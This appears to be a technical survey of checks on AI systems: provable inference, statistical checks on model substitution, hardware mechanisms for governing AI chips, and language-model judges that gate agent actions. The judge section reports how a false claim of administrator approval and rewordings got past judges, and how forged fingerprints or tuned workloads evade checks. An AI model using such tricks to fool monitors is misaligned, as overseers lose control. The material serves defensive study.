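Interactive proofs now work for large language models. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. For each reply, it proves that the committed model gives that output for that prompt. A cryptographic hash of the messages so far supplies the random numbers that the customer would otherwise have to send. The guarantee then relies on cryptographic assumptions and no longer holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing about the weights beyond what the reply reveals.

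Until recently such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that can prove a computation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves runs of Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. FlashProve, from Anthropic and university collaborators, proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its speed and costs. Each system in the table produces proofs on a single graphics processor (GPU).

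| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. These overheads aren't directly comparable, because Sable's is measured against its own whole-number version of the model and FlashProve's against a standard inference engine. With either system, a provider could prove a sample of its replies, or the ones that matter most, but proving all of them would multiply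 its computing bill.

Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, which changes the model slightly. On a standard text collection, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The loss on practical tasks seems smaller. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A customer who accepts a Sable proof knows that the whole-number version produced the reply, which is useful only if the provider serves that version.

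The proof must also rule out cheating through wrap-around arithmetic. Sable calculates modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so if a true sum exceeded the prime, a server could present a much smaller number as the answer. Solberg therefore proves bounds that keep every quantity below the prime. One of the proof rules in Linux's BCF checker was faulty because of a similar confusion between ordinary whole numbers and fixed-size ones.

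The systems differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits openly available models. FlashProve hides the weights, and its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely after the text so far. An optional mode covers a whole reply to a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

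*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove that a model computed its reply correctly when run as providers normally run it, with floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. So far the proofs are for small models. A proof for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses that range from exposing routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model to verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. In each case, the proof establishes which computation produced the text. If the declared model gives dangerous medical advice or emails a passport number to a stranger, the provider can prove that the model produced that output just as easily as it could for a good one.

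### Cheaper statistical checks

A checker that has its own copy of the model can detect most substitutions without a cryptographic proof. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server sends its reply with a compact fingerprint, which records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. The checker runs the model on the finished text and compares the values it gets with those in the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. It can process all the tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as efficient as generating them one by one. Some proposals would assign such recomputation to a guarantee processor, an auditable processor beside the AI chip.

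*TOPLOC* reports that the method made no errors in its tests, which included changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that the method's single threshold failed to detect smaller changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. More fundamentally, they point out that a valid fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text, only that the model processed it. A server could produce any text, run the declared model over it, and send a valid fingerprint.

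Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by fixing the randomness. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number from which both compute the same random noise. For each possible token i, the model produces a score ℓᵢ. Many inference engines add noise gᵢ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and choose the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The checker computes the same totals and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest one. Suppose "Friday" has a total of 2.4, "Thursday" 2.3 and "Sunday" −3. Rounding might explain why the provider returned "Thursday", which is only 0.1 below "Friday", but it almost certainly can't explain "Sunday", which is 5.4 below. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those of runs known to be honest.

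With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated models quantized to 4 bits from honest ones. A variant called Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens. Differences in hardware make detection harder. When the honest runs for one Qwen model came from two types of GPU, the extra variation made it difficult to detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

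Honest mistakes are a good reason to run such checks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and it went unnoticed for weeks. The main drawback for the customer is that the checker needs the model's weights and enough hardware to run it, so the checker is hardly weaker than the system it checks.

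### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit and colleagues proposed a different use of interactive proofs in 2024. They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed checker that the answer is correct. Their main example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, a model answers 18 and adds the numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

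$$4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198 = 18$$

A model can prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 by supplying the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left side, so it also divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. The check doesn't depend on which model gave the answer or how it was trained. A model's average accuracy on a test is weak evidence about any particular answer, but an accepted proof shows that the answer is correct, or makes an error very unlikely if the checker uses randomness. The model can learn to produce such proofs by imitating conversations that the checker accepted, or by receiving a reward each time the checker accepts.

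Someone has to write the checker by hand, so the method only works for questions whose correct answers can be defined exactly. Other researchers train the checker together with the prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites work by Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) on when such training leads to a valid proof system. A trained checker might judge questions whose correct answers nobody can define exactly, but a capable prover may find arguments that fool it.

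The same paper considers a human checker. An earlier version of the idea, by Zhang and Sedoc in 2025, assumed an ideal checker and independent rounds of questioning. Each round of Freivalds' test halves the chance of a mistake because the checker draws a new random vector. Repeated questioning may help a human checker less, because a person who found a misleading argument convincing the first time may well find it convincing again.

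## Circuits and processors that check how AI chips are used

A proof from Sable or FlashProve shows which model produced a reply. But to enforce an export ban or a limit on training runs, a government needs to know where the chips are, whether their owner may use them, and how much computing went into a model. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, which only a few companies can make. Several researchers have therefore proposed building a checker into these chips or putting one next to them.

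### A circuit that stops without a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block does some simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers, or sending data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A remote "off" signal would not be enough, since a thief can keep a chip offline in a shielded room. The blocks instead stop by themselves unless a new approval arrives:

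1. When someone switches the chip on, every block starts with an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner forwards to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
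5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The random number prevents a thief from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion numbers. The chance that a new 128-bit number matches one of them is about 10⁻²⁶. Taking the chip apart doesn't help the thief either, because a public key can check signatures but can't create them.

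A block that performs a billion operations a second needs an allowance of about 86 trillion a day, which fits in a 47-bit counter. Because the counter has a maximum, the block is a finite automaton. Ray's undecidability result for counters that go up and down doesn't apply to it, so engineers can in principle verify it completely. But the block has no access to what the chip is calculating, so it establishes only that someone with the signing key recently approved this chip.

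Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, since a compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator with 80 billion transistors. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit, because a block also needs circuits that detect tampering and hide its activity from measuring equipment. Blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of the chip.

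To unlock a chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without disrupting the jobs they do. One common attack disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment the chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. This can defeat a chip with one central check, but against this design it would have to work thousands of times in different places. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

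A mistake in the circuit, a weakness in the signature method or a stolen signing key could unlock every block, however many there are. Petrie therefore suggests putting several designs on each chip, including one without cryptography. Each block of that design stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. A licence consists of 50 of these bits, which the block chooses at random. A thief who has collected 100 licences over five years knows at most half of the secret, so has to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. That takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) guesses, or roughly a year if the block allows one guess a second.

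This estimate is too optimistic if the block asks for different bits after each wrong guess, since some requests will contain mostly bits that the thief knows. The thief knows each requested bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is then

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{50} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800{,}000}$$

At one guess a second, the thief needs about three weeks on average.

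### Licences, sets of chips and signal delays

Offline licensing is a milder version of the off-switch. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed, so a day's work takes more than three months. Intel already sells optional processor features through licences, so chip makers have some experience with the method.

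Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. A chip in one of RAND's fixed sets can communicate at full speed with the approved chips in that set, but only slowly with any others, so someone could own many chips without being able to combine them into one large cluster. The check is simple because it only compares a chip's identity with a list. One version, from a US government consultation, would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the set, compared with about 900 over the fast links between H100s.

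Newer training methods may make fixed sets less useful. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest training runs.

To check where a chip is, a trusted server can measure how long the chip takes to reply. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a private key of its own, and the server measures the time t until the signed number arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d between them satisfies

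$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Tokyo, this rules out Shanghai, about 1,760 kilometres away, but not the north-eastern corner of China, so the authority needs servers in several places. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough, at a cost of less than a million dollars over several years.

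A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a chip beyond the limit can't pass. A chip in an approved place may still fail if its connection is slow. Relaying the server's question to a distant chip doesn't help a smuggler, since it adds to the delay. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could answer from a computer near the server, so whatever protects that key is part of the trusted base.

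### A programmable checker beside the chip

Each of these checkers has one fixed job. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part report, describe a programmable alternative called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A guarantee processor monitors how the owner uses the AI chip and checks whether that use follows the current rules. It can then sign a certificate that the owner followed a rule, without revealing the model or its training data.

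A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. It might contain a fine mesh of wires whose electrical resistance changes when someone drills through it. The enclosure could preserve evidence of tampering for inspectors, or it could destroy the AI chip with a surge of electricity. It also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a recent Nvidia chip.

The first of Petrie and Aarne's 25 requirements is that the guarantee processor can run general-purpose logic. They expect AI and the rules for it to change quickly, and want to be able to add new checks to chips already in use. The guarantee processor is therefore as expressive as a general-purpose computer, and Rice's theorem applies to its programs. Its operators can still choose programs that are simple enough to analyse.

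The processor also needs reliable information, and if that comes from the AI chip or its owner, the owner may be able to forge it. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", where all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor or through a buffer it can read. The checks then don't depend on trusting the AI chip's inner workings. Network cards already occupy a similar position and often contain programmable processors, so replacing them may be a quick way to add interlocks to existing machines. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's.

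### Counting operations across many chips

Limits on training runs usually apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Developers report these figures themselves and could hide a large run by splitting it into smaller ones that look unrelated. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOPs.

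Petrie and Aarne propose to count every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, whichever chip performed it. A single running total on each chip would give wrong results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, along with its total. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it counts the first 2,000 operations twice and gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

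To prevent this, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every source. Whenever data arrive, the interlock compares the log M that comes with them with its own log L, and keeps the higher value for each source s:

$$L'(s) = \max\bigl(L(s),\ M(s)\bigr)$$

In the example, the logs change as follows:

| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
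| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The entries at chip A now add up to 3,000. Programmers have used the same rule, called "vector clocks", since the 1980s to work out which events in a network could have influenced which others. The log for a million chips is only about 30 megabytes, while the chips exchange gigabytes of data.

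Like Tether's labels, the count errs on the side of including too much, but it can also miss work. Suppose many chips generate practice solutions for a model, and only the chips that succeed send anything. The other chips' work helped to select the solutions, but it appears in no log that reaches the model because, as with leaks through silence, there was no message for the monitor to record.

An owner could hide much more in data from outside. They could save a half-trained model, restart the chips so that their counts return to zero, and load the saved model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. In the first, the interlock records a digital fingerprint of all incoming data, and an auditor later confirms that the data matching it came from people, not from an earlier run.

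The second defence is a long delay. An interlock could reject outside data unless their fingerprint had appeared in a public record at least three months earlier. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, or 27 months plus computing time. Petrie and Aarne put the total at 30 months or more. The delay would also affect honest developers, who couldn't train a model on last week's news. The interlock could let in small amounts of data without delay, as long as the log keeps a running total.

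### Declaring a whole computation

A count is not enough to check other rules, such as a ban on a particular training method. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer declare a compute graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which results each operation uses. If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, the guarantee processor can analyse it and then check that the chips follow it. This works only if the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data. In many current models, called mixtures of experts, it does, because the data determine which parts of the network run.

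Developers of such models would have to declare each operation as it happens. The graph would then contain only the operations the chips performed, so the limits on predicting a program's behaviour would matter less.

The guarantee processor must also confirm that the declarations are true. It can recompute a random part of each result, though such spot checks usually miss a single false step. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of that chip's computing power.

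Compute graphs quickly become too large to store. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten small programs a second and that each program's description takes 1 kilobyte. With 100,000 chips, the graph grows by 1 gigabyte a second, or 86 terabytes a day. With a million chips, it grows by 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can save it. These figures may be much too low, since training software often starts thousands of small programs a second on each chip. The guarantee processors would have to split the analysis or keep only a summary, such as the log of operations.

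Another option is to restrict the programs developers can write. If developers could use the chips only through a programming framework without data-dependent loops, they could declare every computation in advance. Linux applies a similar restriction to eBPF programs so that its verifier can analyse them. However, developers would have to adapt their models to the framework.

If developers declare nothing, a checker can try to infer what the chips are doing from measurements such as power use and network traffic, which is called workload classification. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work. An owner with a copy of the classifier could adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier regularly and running each new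 version on old logs, which may catch cheating that earlier versions missed. They also consider using a language model as the classifier, but it would be about as hard to analyse as the systems it monitors.

### Fixed or programmable

A fixed circuit is easier to audit than a guarantee processor because it has only one job. Inspectors can take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the published design. For Petrie's off-switch, they would also have to confirm that every route through the chip contains security blocks, because otherwise developers could write programs that use only the unprotected parts. Auditors of a guarantee processor have to examine its circuits, its current program and the procedure for replacing that program.

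Nobody can repair a fixed circuit after the chip is sold. If someone finds a way to forge its signatures, the affected blocks become useless. The program in flexHEG can be updated, and Petrie and Aarne propose that an update take effect only if at least k of n chosen parties sign it. Important changes could require more signatures than small ones. An update could also change who must approve later updates, so an audit of the current program is weak evidence about next year's program. Anyone relying on the chip's checks must trust any group that can collect k signatures.

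Backdoors are a concern with both designs. Chip owners may fear that a foreign government will read their data or shut down their chips, while the government may fear that owners have a hidden way to disable the checker. Using a small, well-understood circuit doesn't remove the owners' fear of an off-switch, because the authority can still shut down their chips by refusing to renew the licence. Ansari notes that this would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else, and that better engineering can't remove the objection. Requiring several governments to agree might help, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

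Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against hidden circuits by using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Another option is chips whose circuits are reconfigurable after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't know which part of the chip will do what.

In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using a vintage processor to verify nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the country that owns it wants to keep the design secret. Both sides therefore need a device they trust to measure the object's radiation and reveal only whether it passes. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was also used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they had no reason to include a backdoor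 for that purpose.

The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, less than a tenth as many as one of Petrie's security blocks, but it is a general-purpose processor. Its small size and age make it easier to trust, even though its programs can be hard to analyse. But it is far too slow for an interlock, because it completes only about a million cycles a second, while a modern network card can carry 100 billion bytes a second.

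### How close these checkers are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research. "Research and development" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a working product.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Workload classification, cooperative users | deployable now |
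| Workload classification, users who try to evade it | near-term |
| Location by signal delay, in software | near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | research and development |
| FlexHEG | research and development |
| Fixed sets enforced by the chip | speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | speculative |

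The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a way to count operations on the chip, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne expect chips with built-in guarantee processors to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in the most advanced AI development. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now seems realistic only for devices that engineers can add to existing machines.

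Some partial prototypes exist. One for flexHEG measures power consumption in detail, and developers have tried using software to check the location of H100s. Since Ansari's assessment, Sable and FlashProve have made it possible to prove some computations on ordinary chips, though this takes a lot of computation.

Physical security is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A company that wants to avoid licence fees will mostly look for faults in software. A state with a specialised laboratory can alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive and might leave traces for inspectors to find. Ansari considers a backdoor added at the factory more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

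### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to becoming law in the United States. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, in response to reports that smugglers were taking export-controlled AI chips to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves measures such as slowing chips down for later study.

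The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law but let the Commerce Department choose the type. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would satisfy this requirement, and that owners who can predict an inspection can move smuggled chips out beforehand. The timing of inspections therefore has to be unpredictable, like the checker's random choices in Freivalds' test.

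The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, the company had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

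In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still not law. Its supporters were trying to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to that bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Sources from mid-2026 conflict on whether the full House had also passed the act as a separate bill.

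In November the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Negotiators were due to release the defence bill's final text that month. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which would bring US law closer to offline licensing.

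### What a count of operations leaves out

Even an exact count of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. After three years, 10²⁶ operations would be enough for an ability that used to take 8 × 10²⁶. A checker with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would approve the new model even if the limit was meant to prevent that ability.

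Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but Ansari cites a warning that a limit low enough to stop attacks that use small models would also disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, usually takes less than 1% as many operations as the original training. A model may give better answers if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to the count of training operations.

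In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's answers, so the small model's count of training operations can stay below the limit. FlexHEG's logs would include the large model's operations if the answers reached the small model through monitored chips. If the answers arrived as ordinary outside data, the logs would contain only their fingerprint.

The count of operations doesn't show what a computation is for. One company could train a model on medical textbooks and another an identical model on instructions for making weapons. If they used the same amount of data and the same number of training steps, both would perform the same operations on different numbers. The fingerprints of the two data sets would differ, but nobody can tell from a fingerprint what a text means, so someone would have to read the texts to find out which run was which.

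## Rules that depend on what an action means

A simple lookup can't enforce the assistant's rule about personal data by itself, because it can check the approved list but can't recognise personal data. "She'll be at the oncology clinic on Tuesday" includes no name or number, but it suggests a diagnosis to anyone who knows who "she" is. A nine-digit number may be a passport number or an order number for printer paper. A classifier known as a judge has to decide. It is typically a language model that reads the email and returns a score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold θ.

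For the daily cap, the gate can guarantee that a violation never happens. With a judge, the guarantee becomes a pair of error rates:

$$\alpha(\theta) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \beta(\theta) = P(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation})$$

Here α is the false-block rate and β is the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β. Even when β is low, the chance that a violation gets through grows with the number of attempts. If the judge misses 5% of violations, independently each time, an agent that attempts 20 forbidden emails gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

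### The best possible trade between the two errors

Suppose a judge gives every email one of four scores, and the operator knows how often violations and harmless emails receive each one:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of harmless emails | Misses if the gate blocks this score and above | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Medium | 25% | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Low | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
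| Very low | 5% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The gate should block emails in order of how much more common their scores are among violations than among harmless emails. A high score is 30 times as common among violations, and a medium score about three times. If the operator accepts missing 10% of violations, the gate should block all emails with high and medium scores and a random half of those with low scores, which blocks 25% of harmless emails. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, to show that no other rule based on the same scores can do better. To catch every violation, the gate would have to block every email.

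Only better information can improve the tradeoff. Ray tested this with 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used for FORGE. Each call appeared twice with identical text, once as an instruction from the user and once from an untrusted source. A judge that sees only the call can't distinguish the two. When the judges also saw the source, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. Smaller models made little or no use of the source. One with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, and one with half a billion did so in all 123.

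### Setting the threshold from examples

In practice, nobody knows the exact shares in such a table. Ray instead sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that needs only a sample of n known violations. The judge scores them all, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where δ is the largest acceptable miss rate and

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$$

With 19 examples and a target of 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. If a new violation resembles the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it scores below all 19 examples, and gets through, at most 1 time in 20.

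With 18 examples, k is 0 and the gate has to block everything, which meets the target but makes the assistant useless. ConfGuard needed at least 19 engines for the same reason. Longer tasks need more examples. If an agent takes up to 20 actions and the operator wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through, Ray's basic method divides the target by 20, which requires 399 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but the recorded tasks must then resemble future ones.

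The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 examples, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none is among the lowest-scoring tenth of violations, in which case the threshold is too high and the true miss rate exceeds 10%. The guarantee averages over kinds of violation too, so a judge that misses every violation written in Welsh can still meet a 5% target if few violations are in Welsh.

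Better judges make the same target much less costly. Ray calibrated four sizes of Qwen2.5 on a small set of 60 labelled tool calls. The table gives the share of harmless calls that each one blocked:

| Target miss rate | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
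| 30% | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

The first row reflects the shortage of examples, and the first column reflects a judge that did barely better than chance. On the emails in this set, the 7-billion-parameter model was good at recognising forbidden personal data, scoring a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless email about 98% of the time.

### A test of 23 judges

Ray then compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges included open models, commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.5, and safety classifiers. Depending on the judge, a random attacker's goal scored higher than a random user task 66% to 86% of the time. The figure for Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, was 81%, and no other judge was significantly better. Larger models weren't consistently better, but the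 test was too small to show that any two judges were equally good.

For calibration, Ray repeatedly split the data in half, which left fewer than 19 violations in each half. As a result, all 23 judges blocked everything when the target was 5%. With a target of 10%, Gemma missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a target of 20%, it missed about 14%, but the upper limit of the estimate was 26%, so it may not have met the target. Ray tried four targets for each judge, or 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them. The judge met the target with enough certainty to confirm it in 26, and seemed to meet it in the other 42, but the result was too uncertain to confirm.

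These results probably understate what a judge can do in practice. The judges received only a short instruction, without the conversation that would show who gave it, and a request to pay a certain account can look ordinary out of context. Newer models may also do better.

Error rates from one test may not apply to another. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but 46% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% in both tests.

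An attacker can also write text to fool the judge, which breaks the assumption that new violations resemble the examples. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action and retested 11 judges with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Eight missed significantly more attacks, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The two Claude models missed fewer attacks, though this could be chance.

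A second judge may not help much if the same wording gets past both. In a smaller test on 34 attacks, a single rewording got past two large judges in 41% of cases. If an operator could prove that no rewording raises the miss rate by more than some margin, they could restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target. Ray lists finding a way to prove this as an open problem. The cap and the revocation rule don't have this weakness, because neither depends on how the agent words its request.

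### How blocking changes what happens next

Error rates measured without a gate can also mislead because blocking an action may change what an assistant does next. Two assistants might behave identically when nothing stops them, each proposing one action that may be a violation and then a harmless one. If a gate blocks the first action, one assistant stops, while the other proposes a new action that may also be a violation. If the judge can't tell whether these doubtful actions are violations and the gate must let no violation through, the gate has to block the first assistant once and the second twice. If half of the doubtful actions are harmless, the gate blocks an average of 0.5 harmless actions per task for the first assistant and 1 for the second. Recordings made without the gate are the same for both assistants, so the operator can't use them to predict how many harmless actions the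 gate will block.

A gate can block fewer harmless actions if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. Ray solved a two-step model exactly, with a 5% limit on unsafe tasks. The best gate with a full memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless actions per task, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with fixed thresholds.

Ray also ran a small Qwen agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks under attack, first without a gate and then with two different ones:

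| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25.4% | 45 (4.7%) |
| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 18.0% | 4 (0.4%) |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 24.3% | 30 (3.2%) |

The 3-billion judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. It blocked 85% of the calls even in the 560 tasks where no attack succeeded without a gate, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7-billion judge had much less effect on the agent's work, but its overall reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

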